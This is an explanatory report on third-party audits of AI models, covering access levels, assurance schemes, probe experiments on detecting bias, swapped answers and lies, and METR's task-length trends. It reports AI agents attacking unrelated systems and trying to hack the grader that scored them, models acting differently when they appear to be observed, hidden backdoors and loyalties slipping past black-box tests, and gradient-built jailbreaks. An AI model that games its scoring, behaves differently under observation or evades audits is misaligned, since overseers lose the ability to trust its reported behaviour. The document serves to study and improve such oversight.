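# Regular third-party audits of AI models as early warning: what they can detect and what they miss

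## What a third-party audit is and what early warning requires

A third-party audit of an AI model is an examination of the model, or of its developer, by an organisation that the developer neither owns nor governs. The developer is the company that trains the model and usually also deploys it, or makes it available for use. The auditor checks its findings against a criterion fixed beforehand, such as a public claim by the developer, a legal duty or a technical standard. Accountants have long examined company books in this way, and laboratories test the batteries in household appliances, but the practice is new for AI. Its advocates want it partly to reassure customers and governments, so that they need not take a developer's word. They also want early warning, meaning a credible sign of a risk that reaches someone able to act before serious harm occurs.

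### Audits and their neighbours

People often use "audit", "evaluation" and "red-teaming" interchangeably, as Bogen (2025) complained in *Assessing AI*, a survey for the non-profit Center for Democracy and Technology. But the activities differ in ways that matter for early warning.

An evaluation is a test, or set of tests, of what a model can do or tends to do. A tester might ask a model several hundred questions about dangerous viruses and count the right answers. An audit may contain many evaluations, and the auditor has to judge what the scores show. A high score on virus questions could mean that the model would help someone make a weapon, or only that it has learned a lot of microbiology. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of leading developers, lists this question among the things an outside reviewer should check. Auditors also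 confirm that specific claims are true, such as a developer's figure for the computing power used in training. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this verification.

Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a model fail. Bogen distinguishes between discovering harms nobody has thought of, which requires a broad mix of people who are free to test as they choose, and checking whether a particular safeguard holds, which a few specialists may do better. Finding a failure proves that it exists but does not show how often ordinary users would encounter it, and finding none does not prove much.

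An incident investigation starts with something that has already gone wrong, so investigators know roughly where to look, which an auditor usually does not. In August 2026 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published an investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack into the "grader" that scored their performance. Amodei, who runs OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, treats the incident as a warning of worse to come, since it hurt nobody and did little economic damage.

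The examiner's relationship to the developer matters as much as the method. A developer's own staff know the model best and have the most access to it, and *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) argues that nothing can substitute for their internal tests. But they work for the company whose product they may have to criticise. Contracted examiners are outsiders who work on terms agreed with the developer. The Frontier Model Forum describes three uses for them: checking the developer's own tests, testing the same claims by different methods, and adding expertise or staff. In the last role, they help with the work more than they check it. Fully independent examiners choose their own questions and publish what they like, but they often have no more access to the model than a paying customer.

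*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) notes that some people call an audit "third-party" when the company under audit pays a consultant to do it, while others reserve the term for audits by examiners with no such tie. Readers therefore can't tell much from the label alone about how independent the examiner was.

### What there is to examine, and when

To build a language model, a developer first gathers and filters a huge collection of text. In pre-training, the model predicts what comes next in this text, and software adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce its mistakes. This takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). The developer then refines the model in post-training, rewarding the answers it wants and penalising others, and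 alternates training with tests until the model meets its specification. After that, the developer adds filters that block harmful requests, access to the web, and scaffolding, which is software that lets the model plan, use tools and carry out tasks with many steps. A model working in this way is an agent, and its mistakes can be actions, such as deleting a file, as well as wrong sentences. Developers release the system to their own staff, to customers or to both, and keep changing it afterwards with further training and new tools.

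Before a large training run, an auditor can test the weaker models that preceded it. During the run, an auditor can test intermediate versions, which Shevlane and colleagues wanted researchers to test at regular intervals. After post-training, an auditor can test the system as customers will use it, with its filters on, or test the model with the filters off to see what capabilities would be available to someone who bypassed them. After release, an auditor can examine records of real use.

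A developer may use a model internally before any customer sees it, or never sell it at all, and Brundage and colleagues point out that harm can arise from internal use too. An audit shortly before public launch examines the model at only one point in its development and use, and it comes late if the developer's engineers have already been using it for months.

### Early warning as a chain of five steps

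An audit gives early warning only if the risk leaves a trace, the auditor can see the trace, the auditor recognises it, the report reaches someone with the power to act, and that person acts in time.

Some risks leave no trace until late. Developers hope to learn about a large model by studying smaller ones, but Shevlane and colleagues warned that certain abilities emerge only at greater scale. An auditor would not find those abilities in the smaller models because they would not be there yet. Other risks leave traces that the auditor cannot see, perhaps in the training data or in the logs of a model that only the developer's staff use.

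Testers can overlook a model's flaws or abilities even when they have the means to find them. Raji and colleagues recount that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology regularly tested commercial face-recognition software but for years did not measure differences between demographic groups. It did so only after Gender Shades, an audit by an outside group called the Algorithmic Justice League, and found that the software was up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. Regular testing had not revealed this because every round left out that comparison. Similarly, GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step made it significantly more capable.

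A company can also keep a finding to itself. Facebook reportedly suppressed its own researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation, and an outside auditor under a non-disclosure agreement may be no better able to warn people outside the company. But Brundage and colleagues report that two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have found safety problems in unreleased models that the developers then fixed before launch.

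Because each step depends on the one before, the chances multiply. If each of the five steps has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding once the previous one has, the whole chain succeeds about 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵). At 80 per cent per step, it succeeds about 33 per cent of the time, and making auditors perfect at recognising what they see would raise that only to about 41 per cent. The numbers are hypothetical, but they show why better tests can achieve little if access, reporting and response don't improve.

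Any warning system can be measured by its sensitivity, false-alarm rate and lead time. Suppose a landlord fits smoke alarms in 1,000 flats. Over a year, 10 flats catch fire and the alarm sounds in 9 of them, so its sensitivity, the share of real dangers it signals, is 90 per cent. Burnt toast sets off the alarm in 99 of the other 990 flats, so the false-alarm rate, the share of flats without a fire where the alarm sounds, is 10 per cent. Lead time is the time between a warning and the harm it warns of. If the alarm sounds four minutes before smoke fills the stairwell, most adults have enough time to leave, but someone who needs help on the stairs may not.

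Only 9 of the landlord's 108 alarms, or one in twelve, meant a fire, even though the device sounded for nine fires in ten and stayed quiet in nine safe flats in ten. Most of the alarms were false because fires are uncommon. With so many false alarms, the landlord can expect some tenants to take the battery out.

An audit's sensitivity is the share of dangerous models that the auditor flags. It is harder to establish than a smoke alarm's, because a missed fire is soon discovered and a missed flaw in a model may not be. False alarms also do harm, since a developer delays a harmless model and may take the next warning less seriously. The lead time must be long enough for the response, which could mean adding a filter or retraining the model. Governments therefore face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma": acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for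 conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Several developers faced a version of this dilemma in 2025, when their tests could not rule out that new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. They released the models with additional safeguards rather than wait for proof.

### From biased algorithms to frontier models

Third-party scrutiny of AI grew out of work on unfair software. Academics, journalists and campaigners examined the algorithms used in online advertising, tenant screening, hiring and criminal justice, often without the companies' cooperation, and their findings led to lawsuits, moratoriums and redesigns. By 2022 lawmakers were drafting audit requirements, but Raji and colleagues found that most proposals relied on companies to audit themselves. They drew lessons from finance, environmental protection and health care on how to choose and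 pay auditors, give them access and publish their results. The outside studies they praised had mostly exposed harm that algorithms were already causing.

ARC Evals, the evaluations team of a non-profit called the Alignment Research Center, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before their wider release in 2023. The team was looking for "self-proliferation", a model's ability to escape control, earn money and run copies of itself on rented computers. That year, Shevlane and colleagues, a group that included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argued that developers should study weaker models for early warning signs before training stronger ones, and that outside auditors should help judge whether a model is safe to deploy. They also described the supply of such auditors as under-developed. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient* (2024) still found no well-established norms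 for AI audits.

Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field again as of December 2025 and found that outside assessments were voluntary, covered a few developers, and focused on what models could do, with little attention to how the companies managed risk. Most were done only once. In January 2026 the group proposed a much more demanding practice called "frontier AI auditing", where a frontier system is one no more than a year behind the best. Outside auditors would rigorously verify developers' safety and security claims and evaluate their systems and practices against relevant standards. They would have deep and secure access to non-public information, assess the company as a whole, and state their confidence using four assurance levels. Miles Brundage, who had spent seven years at OpenAI, launched a think tank to promote the idea, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief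 creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*.

Support then came from inside the industry. The Decoder reported that Amodei called for mandatory third-party testing in four areas of risk, modeled on aircraft inspection. In September 2026 he committed Anthropic to hosting outside evaluators with access similar to that of employees. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that by December six companies had promised the White House that they would each hire an external auditor by the end of the year.

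### The hope and the doubt

Other industries mostly came under strict outside oversight after people had died. Brundage and colleagues note that the United States began requiring approval of medicines before sale only after a toxic drug, sulfanilamide, killed more than 100 people in 1937, and that aviation standards rose sharply after high-profile accidents such as the Grand Canyon crash of 1956. For AI, they hope for "dramatic safety and security progress without catastrophe as a necessary catalyst". Brundage told Kahn that people who buy a vacuum cleaner can rely on its battery not to catch fire because independent laboratories have tested it.

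The comparison makes AI auditing look a little better than it is. Laboratories know how batteries fail, and the batteries sold are the same as the ones tested. Auditors of a general-purpose model have no complete list of the ways it could do harm, and the developer keeps changing the model. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this second problem, writing that an accurate conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, so they want audits to continue after release.

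Some of the doubters think that institutions will spoil the idea. Raji and colleagues concluded that a turn to audits alone was unlikely to make anyone accountable, and the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from September 2026, warned that a badly built system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, expects auditors with a desk at the developer's office to make friends there and lose the will to criticise. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Both were speaking to Krywko, for *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

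The most direct doubt about audits as early warning is that models may behave differently when tested. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, reported in August 2026 that frontier models change their behaviour depending on who the user appears to be. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer employees of AI companies more cautiously. Chiodo concludes that nobody should trust test environments alone, and that auditors must find a way to sample a model's behaviour when it has no sign of being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, is not convinced that reading random samples of a model's interactions would be enough. "It doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen," he told Krywko.

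## What different levels of access let an auditor find

Early warning fails when a risk leaves a trace that the auditor cannot see. What the auditor can see depends on the access the developer provides, which ranges from an ordinary customer login to the model's weights and the company's own test results. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) sorts these arrangements into black-box, grey-box, white-box and outside-the-box access. Later work mostly keeps these terms but sometimes uses them with slightly different meanings.

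### Four kinds of access

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics by agreeing with whichever side they say they are on.

With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. The auditor might write a few hundred political questions, put each one to the chatbot twice with only the user's declared politics changed, and compare the replies. If the replies shift, the chatbot panders, but if they don't, the auditor knows only that it did not pander on those questions in that wording. Nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter. Casper and colleagues therefore consider black-box tests unreliable for finding jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and backdoors (planted behaviours that appear only after a particular trigger). *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges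 Black-Box Audits* (2026) supports this view. In its study of one such planted behaviour, five fixed sets of black-box tests detected none of the hidden loyalties until the auditors learned whom the model served, and few even then. Asking the chatbot to explain itself doesn't help much either, because the reasons a language model gives for an answer often differ from the process that produced it.

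A developer can widen black-box access considerably without revealing the model's internals. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways to do this. The developer can let the auditor query versions saved at different points in training, switch off the safety filters, or read the chain of thought, the text a model generates while working through a problem. The developer can also supply a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. When the customer's version declines to answer a question about pathogens, the auditor can use the helpful-only version to find out whether the model lacks the knowledge or has learned to refuse.

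Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, most often the probabilities from which it picks each word. Suppose the chatbot answers a political question with "yes" or "no", and stating the user's politics raises the chance of "yes" from 50 to 60 per cent. An auditor who sees only the answers would have to ask about 400 times with the politics stated and 400 times without to be reasonably sure of the difference, while one who sees the probabilities needs to ask only once each way. The auditor still has to choose the right question, because measuring the bias precisely on one question doesn't show whether it appears on another.

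Charnock's group also counts fine-tuning on the auditor's own data as grey-box access. Fine-tuning is further training on a small set of examples, and it can bring back abilities that the developer tried to suppress. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety training. An auditor who can fine-tune a model can therefore estimate what a thief could make it do, or what a customer could make it do if the developer sells fine-tuning as a service.

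White-box access lets auditors examine everything inside the model, including its weights, its activations (the numbers it computes between input and output) and its gradients (which measure how a small change in any of those numbers would alter the output). Software can use the gradients to calculate which changes to a prompt would most increase the chance of a harmful answer, make those changes and repeat. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish, so a human tester would be very unlikely to find them. Auditors can also change the activations directly, which researchers call a latent-space attack. A model that stays harmless under this attack offers stronger assurance than one that has only passed a list of test prompts, although a failure under the attack may not correspond to anything a user could type.

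To study pandering, a white-box auditor could train a probe, a small program that takes the chatbot's activations as input, to predict which politics the user declared. If no probe can do this, the chatbot probably isn't treating the two groups differently, and this is better evidence than any number of matching replies. If a probe succeeds, the information is present in the model, but it may not affect the answers.

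White-box methods have sometimes found what black-box tests missed. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) describes a bias audit that altered the models' internals and often found substantial bias where comparing inputs and outputs had shown little. But *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) reports a case where internals added nothing. For each of 108 models with known tampering, the auditor had to rank 141 tasks by how likely it was that someone had tampered with the model's training on them. Comparing each model's word probabilities with those of the original, untampered model worked better than comparing their internal states. Using internal states put every affected task in the top three only when the auditor also had clean fine-tuned models for comparison, which a real auditor may not have.

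Outside-the-box access gives an auditor information about the model, such as its training data, documentation, code, usage logs and the developer's own test results. The auditor of the chatbot could check whether the developer had rewarded it in post-training for agreeing with people. This information can reveal where a problem came from and where to test next. For example, researchers who searched widely used public training datasets found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. But documents and data don't show how the finished model behaves, and the auditor often has to trust that the material provided is complete.

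The amount of information auditors receive can vary as much as their depth of access. Charnock and colleagues note that OpenAI once told METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. With the full internal reports, METR could have checked this itself. Auditors can also have plenty of one kind of access and none of another. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices after the Hugging Face incident, but they could not query the main model involved.

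### The argument of 2024

As of January 2024, the publicly known outside audits of leading proprietary models had relied on black-box access and a few documents, such as model cards, which are short summaries of a model. Casper and colleagues argued that this was not enough for a rigorous audit, mainly because queries alone cannot rule out a failure without further assumptions. In their view, auditors who want evidence of safety need some understanding of how the model arrives at its outputs.

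They also pointed out that attackers were already benefiting from white-box methods. Some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Anthropic's 2023 model Claude 2 came from researchers who used the internals of openly available models to calculate harmful prompts, then tried those prompts on the closed models. An auditor with only black-box access to a closed model can use the same method, but it works only if the closed model shares the open model's weaknesses.

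A model can also pass a black-box audit without being safe. When a filter blocks a harmful answer, the auditor can't tell whether the underlying model is safe. And a developer who knows what the tests contain can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Casper's group thought that a poor audit could be worse than none, because it might persuade the public and regulators to trust a system without good reason. They also feared that regulators would adopt black-box access as the standard because the industry was used to it.

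The paper gave stronger evidence of what white-box methods could do than of how much they would add to an audit. White-box attacks were dominant mainly in research on image recognition, and researchers had thoroughly explained the inner workings of networks only for simple tasks. The paper did not measure how many more problems an auditor finds with each additional level of access. It concluded that auditors should always disclose what access they had, and that closer scrutiny calls for deeper access. It added that deep access does not guarantee a rigorous audit, since the incentives of the auditor and the developer can still undermine it.

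### Levels of access and levels of assurance

By January 2026, the EU had a code of practice for general-purpose AI that asked developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, without specifying what that was. Charnock and colleagues tried to fill the gap by describing access along three dimensions: how deeply the evaluator can examine the model, how much information comes with it, and how long the evaluator has. They then combined these into three access levels:

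- AL1 gives the evaluator black-box access, including the helpful-only version and the chain of thought, together with basic information and at least 20 business days. It should reveal obvious weaknesses, and they consider it suitable for minor updates and low-risk models.
- AL2 adds word probabilities, fine-tuning and detailed descriptions of the developer's own tests. The evaluator can test safeguards harder and estimate capabilities more accurately, which matters when a new model is much more capable than the last.
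- AL3 adds activations, gradients, full internal reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data, with more than 20 business days to use them. It is for cases where the decision to release a model depends on the evaluation.

The 20 days come from the EU code, which considers them adequate for most evaluations. Evaluators have often had much less time. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, an independent testing organisation, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. With so little time, evaluators mostly run existing tests and can seldom design new ones or repeat those that went wrong. But during longer access, the developer may keep changing the model, so that the version tested differs from the one customers get.

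More of one dimension of access only partly makes up for less of another. With word probabilities, an evaluator needs fewer queries for the same precision, which saves time, but a week is too short to make much use of gradients or a thousand pages of internal reports. A backdoor may be very hard to find through queries, even with the whole training dataset. Charnock's group thought every leading developer could provide AL2. They knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed model.

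The AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues proposed in the same month instead describe how confident a reader can be in an audit's conclusions. They take into account the auditor's access, but also the audit's scope and duration and how far the auditor relies on the company's word.

| Level | Scope | Access | Duration | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | One system and the decisions about it | Queries to several versions, with filters on or off; chain of thought; word scores; a few internal documents | A few weeks to a few months | Some; the auditor largely trusts the company's statements |
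| AAL-2, moderate | One or more systems, and company practices more broadly | Grey-box access; samples of logs and training data; safety documents; staff interviews | Months at least | Moderate; the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence but assumes that the company is not deceiving anyone |
| AAL-3, high | All the company's activities | White-box access to all models; training data; any process or member of staff | Several years | High; only sophisticated deception or weaknesses common to the industry should escape |
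| AAL-4, very high | The whole company, including its hardware | Tamper-evident records; inspections at short notice by several independent teams | Continuous | Very high, even if the company is trying to cheat |

An AAL-1 audit can find dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out, such as the ability to write working code for a cyberattack. It can miss capabilities that take skilled elicitation (getting a model to show the most it can do), and it can't detect a model that the company hasn't disclosed. The auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack. That finding is useful, but it applies only to that system and those three weeks of testing.

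At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the company's tests and checks that the model under audit is the one in use. This can expose sloppiness and selective reporting of good results, but not a problem in a part of the company the auditor did not sample. The auditor has a good chance of finding a large training run the company has concealed only at AAL-3.

Brundage and colleagues estimated very roughly that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, while the two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible, but Brundage and colleagues guessed that with heavy investment AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027.

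These schemes label the same kinds of access differently. Brundage's group counts the model's raw word scores as black-box access at AAL-1, while Charnock's group counts them as grey-box. Fine-tuning is a white-box technique in Casper's classification and a grey-box one in Charnock's. Anyone comparing two audits should therefore check what each auditor received.

### How much is access worth?

All these schemes are based on the assumption that deeper access helps, but none measures by how much. In November 2026, Goyal, Cen and Ho published an experiment that measured this in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* They asked whether an auditor who lacks access can make up for it with more data or computing power.

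Their simulated auditor was a probe, a small neural network trained to carry out one audit task. They varied the probe's access, data and compute. Access started with the model's output alone, then extended to its raw score or word probabilities, and then to its hidden layers (the stages of calculation between input and output), one at a time, starting from the layer nearest the output. Data meant the number of queries or recorded exchanges the probe could learn from. Compute meant the probe's size, measured in parameters, or adjustable numbers. They ran every combination 64 times to separate real differences from luck.

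#### Estimating a fairness gap

For the first task, Goyal's group trained 1,650 small classifiers, programs that answer yes or no, as a bank's software might about loan applicants. Each input had five characteristics, including which of two groups it belonged to. The fairness gap is the difference between the groups' rates of "yes". If 70 per cent of one group and 50 per cent of the other get a "yes", the gap is 0.20. The probe had to estimate the gap using between 4 and 100 queries, and the group measured its average error.

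Larger probes reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large. Full access to the hidden layers reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

This makes sense because a fairness gap is a difference in a model's outputs between groups. If an auditor makes *n* queries, half for each group, and compares the two rates of "yes", the standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) is at most 1/√*n*, or 0.50 for 4 queries and 0.10 for 100. The auditor's main problem is having too few answers, and looking inside the classifier does little to solve it.

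#### Detecting a swapped answer

In the second task, the probe had to detect when a dishonest developer answered the auditor's query with the model's response to a different one. Goyal's group trained 1,500 more small classifiers and made the swaps hard to spot. For each query, they found the most similar input that got the opposite answer with about the same confidence, and reported the response to that input instead.

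They scored the probe by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen swapped response a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. For example, if two swapped responses score 0.9 and 0.4 and two honest ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the swapped response scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.50, and a perfect detector scores 1.

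With only the yes-or-no predictions, the probe stayed at about 0.50 regardless of its size or the number of queries, because a plausible "yes" doesn't reveal which input produced it. Averaged over all amounts of data and compute, the raw score added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing and the first hidden layer 0.05. Together these bring the average to roughly 0.69, which includes settings with a single query per model, where the probe did little better than chance. Going beyond about 100 queries per model hardly helped. The first hidden layer probably mattered because it is closest to the input and preserves details that later layers discard.

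The developer in this experiment cheated in only one way, by running the model on the wrong input and passing on the genuine internals that resulted. Goyal's group did not test a developer that tries to fabricate internals to fit the auditor's query, which would be more work and might be harder to catch.

#### Detecting lies

The third task used four real language models with openly available weights, one each from the Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters. The data came from Liars' Bench, a public collection of honest and dishonest replies. In the part used for training, a user asks whether a simple statement is true, such as "Bishkek is the name of a city", and hidden instructions tell the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave the wrong answer to a question it otherwise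 gets right. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instructions.

The average AUROC over the four models, for the largest probe, was as follows.

| What the probe received | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the reply | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Also a summary of word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Also one hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Also five more hidden layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

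Access to one hidden layer and 100 transcripts gave a score of 0.92, slightly higher than the 0.90 from 3,000 transcripts with no hidden layers. Reaching 0.90 required word probabilities, which many chatbots do not reveal, and the text alone gave 0.86. Almost all the benefit of access to hidden layers came from the one nearest the output, and each additional layer added 0.01 or less on average. Making the probe 25 times larger raised the score by at most 0.035.

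The averages combine models with very different results. With a smaller probe and only the text of 3,000 replies, the AUROC was 0.78 for Mistral and 0.91 for Gemma. Full access raised it by 0.21 for Mistral and 0.08 for Gemma. A regulator who based access requirements on Gemma alone would set them too low for Mistral.

Even a detector with an AUROC of 0.98 can raise many false alarms. If the scores of lies and of honest replies follow bell curves of equal width, it can catch about 93 per cent of lies while wrongly flagging about 7 per cent of honest replies, or some 70,000 in every million.

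Goyal and colleagues then tested the trained probes on new kinds of lies. The model either denied knowing something it knew after a user stated a harmful purpose, deliberately picked the wrong option in a multiple-choice question about weapons, or lied about its own character. With all the data and full access, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the kinds of lies used in training to 0.67 on the new ones. On the multiple-choice lies, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than chance, at 0.49 and 0.47.

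More access and more training data sometimes made detection worse. For those two models, probes given the word probabilities but no hidden layers did better on the multiple-choice lies than probes with full access. Training on 3,000 transcripts instead of 100 also lowered the average score on new lies by 0.015 to 0.028 at every access level that included hidden layers. The probes had likely overfitted, learning features peculiar to their training examples. These perhaps included traces of the instruction to deceive, which would be missing when a model lies for some other reason.

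For early warning, this is the most troubling of the three results. An auditor hopes to catch kinds of deception that nobody has yet collected examples of, and the probes did badly at this. Even with access to every activation in the model, an auditor using a probe trained on past examples of deception might miss new kinds.

#### From small models to frontier systems

The small classifiers are useful because Goyal's group could train well over a thousand of them and knew the right answer for each. They show that the value of access depends on what the auditor is looking for. The reasons also apply to large models, where a fairness gap is still a property of the outputs and an auditor still learns little from a bare "yes" about how the model reached it. But the numbers would not carry over, because these classifiers had five inputs and three hidden layers, while frontier models process long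 documents and write their own plans.

The lie-detection tests used models closer to the systems that worry people, since models of 72 billion parameters are in everyday use. But they covered only one type of audit and relied on short, mostly staged exchanges with open models. An auditor of a frontier system would seldom have thousands of replies already labelled as lies or honest answers, and would have no way of knowing whether the labels covered the kind of deception that mattered. The scores are also only a lower limit on what an auditor could achieve with the same resources, because a better method might score higher.

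The experiment also tests only part of the 2024 argument. Its probes read activations but never changed them. The experiment did not include fine-tuning the models, using gradients to look for dangerous prompts or examining training data, which were among the main reasons Casper and colleagues gave for wanting more than black-box access. The finding that one hidden layer provides nearly all the benefit applies to this way of detecting lies, and does not establish that auditors need nothing else.

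### What developers fear, and how auditors could get access safely

Developers most often object that access exposes trade secrets, and the worry has some basis. Researchers have used word probabilities to work out details of a commercial model's architecture, and an outsider with activations and gradients might reconstruct part of the model itself. A list of training data reveals choices the developer spent a lot of money to get right. Evaluators who work for several companies could also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

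A second worry, which the public shares, is theft and misuse. A helpful-only model would help a dishonest evaluator carry out a cyberattack, and an evaluator's notes on how to get past a filter would be useful to criminals. Privacy is also a concern because training data and logs can contain personal information. Ordinary customer access carries these risks too. Goyal and colleagues note that people have already used it to extract training data and to copy models by training new ones on their answers.

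Developers also have less respectable reasons to refuse deep access. Casper and colleagues suggest that it could expose poor performance or careless risk management, and perhaps lead to legal liability. They quote Google, which told the EU in 2021 that there would always be "better methods for verifying the performance of an AI system" than access to its source code, such as input-output auditing. Google offered no evidence. The later experiment suggests that testing inputs and outputs is good enough for measuring a fairness gap but useless for detecting a swapped answer.

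Developers can reduce much of the risk by letting auditors use the model's internals without giving them a copy. Casper's group calls one version of this "de facto white-box" access. The auditor sends instructions to the developer's servers, which run the analysis and return the results, while the weights stay on the servers. In another version, the auditor develops tests on a mock model with mock data, then submits them to run on the real one. Neither is simple to get right. Some results that look harmless, such as the products of weights and activations, can be enough to reconstruct the weights, so someone has to settle disputes over which requests are safe.

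A secure enclave is a sealed-off part of a computer chip that can run a program on data from two parties without revealing either party's data to the other. The developer can keep the model secret and the auditor can keep the test questions secret, which also makes it harder for the developer to prepare the model for the test. OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but according to Brundage and colleagues only on small systems that were not in commercial use. Such tools still need to become faster and easier to use before auditors can rely on them for the largest models.

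The low-tech alternative is for auditors to work in a secure room at the developer's premises, on the developer's computers, with temporary accounts and a record of every file they open. The International Atomic Energy Agency has long sent inspectors into nuclear facilities, and companies planning a merger share confidential figures in "clean rooms" that keep the information from staff who might exploit it. Some AI developers have agreed to a similar arrangement, in which they host embedded evaluators. Non-disclosure agreements and penalties for leaks can back up any of these arrangements. Casper's group point out that AI companies regularly hire researchers from one another, so their own employees may be a greater source of leaks than auditors.

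All this takes staff time, and a company in a hurry to release a model may have little to spare. Charnock and colleagues suggest using standard terms, so that the parties do not have to negotiate every audit from scratch, and assigning one employee to handle the auditor's requests. They consider the remaining risks of AL2 small enough for developers to grant it now.

Goyal and colleagues suggest that a developer who refuses access to a model's internals could offer more queries or computing power instead. That would be a fair exchange in an audit for bias, but it would not help an auditor establish whether the developer is reporting the model's real answers. In their experiment, predictions alone did not raise detection above chance, no matter how many there were. For such cases, Brundage and colleagues propose that the auditor should count a refusal without good reason against the company,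 as financial auditors already do.

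## What repeated tests can show about emerging risks

Testing successive models on the same problems shows how fast an ability is growing, and an auditor can use that rate to estimate when the ability will become dangerous. A single score seldom gives such a warning. If a model solves 30 per cent of a set of hacking problems, nobody can tell from that number alone whether danger is a month or ten years away.

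### From repeated scores to lead time

The auditor picks a set of tests and runs it on each new model with the same tools, computing budget and scoring rules. The auditor then plots each score against the model's release date and fits a trend line. Meanwhile, the auditor and the developer, or a regulator, agree on a danger threshold, the score at which stronger safeguards have to be in place. They need to do this early because a company with a finished model to sell will be tempted to argue for a higher threshold. Finally, the auditor extends the trend line to the threshold. If serious harm becomes possible at that point, the time left until then is the lead time.

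Suppose the best model can carry out cyberattacks that would take a human expert one hour, this figure doubles every four months, and the threshold is eight hours. The model is three doublings away (two hours, four, eight), so the lead time is twelve months. In general:

lead time = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ present level)

Now suppose weak elicitation hid half of the model's ability, and it can actually manage two-hour attacks. Only two doublings remain, so the developer has eight months instead of twelve. If it needs ten months to prepare its safeguards, they will be ready two months late, although the developer expects to have two months to spare.

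### The length of tasks that models complete

The best-known series of tests comes from METR, which tests models mainly on software tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure used in the series, the 50 per cent time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, at which a model succeeds half the time. A two-hour horizon refers to the human's working time, and the model usually finishes much sooner.

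METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks and averages their successful times. When a new model arrives, staff try it on a small development set to find the scaffold that suits it best. The model then attempts each task in a larger test set six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated the scoring. METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

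chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. This is an average over tasks. On tasks of roughly the length of its horizon, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The whole exercise takes at least one or two weeks, which comes out of the lead time.

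The figures below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), except the last. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reported that figure shortly after METR published it. Anthropic developed the Claude models, and OpenAI developed the others.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
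| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
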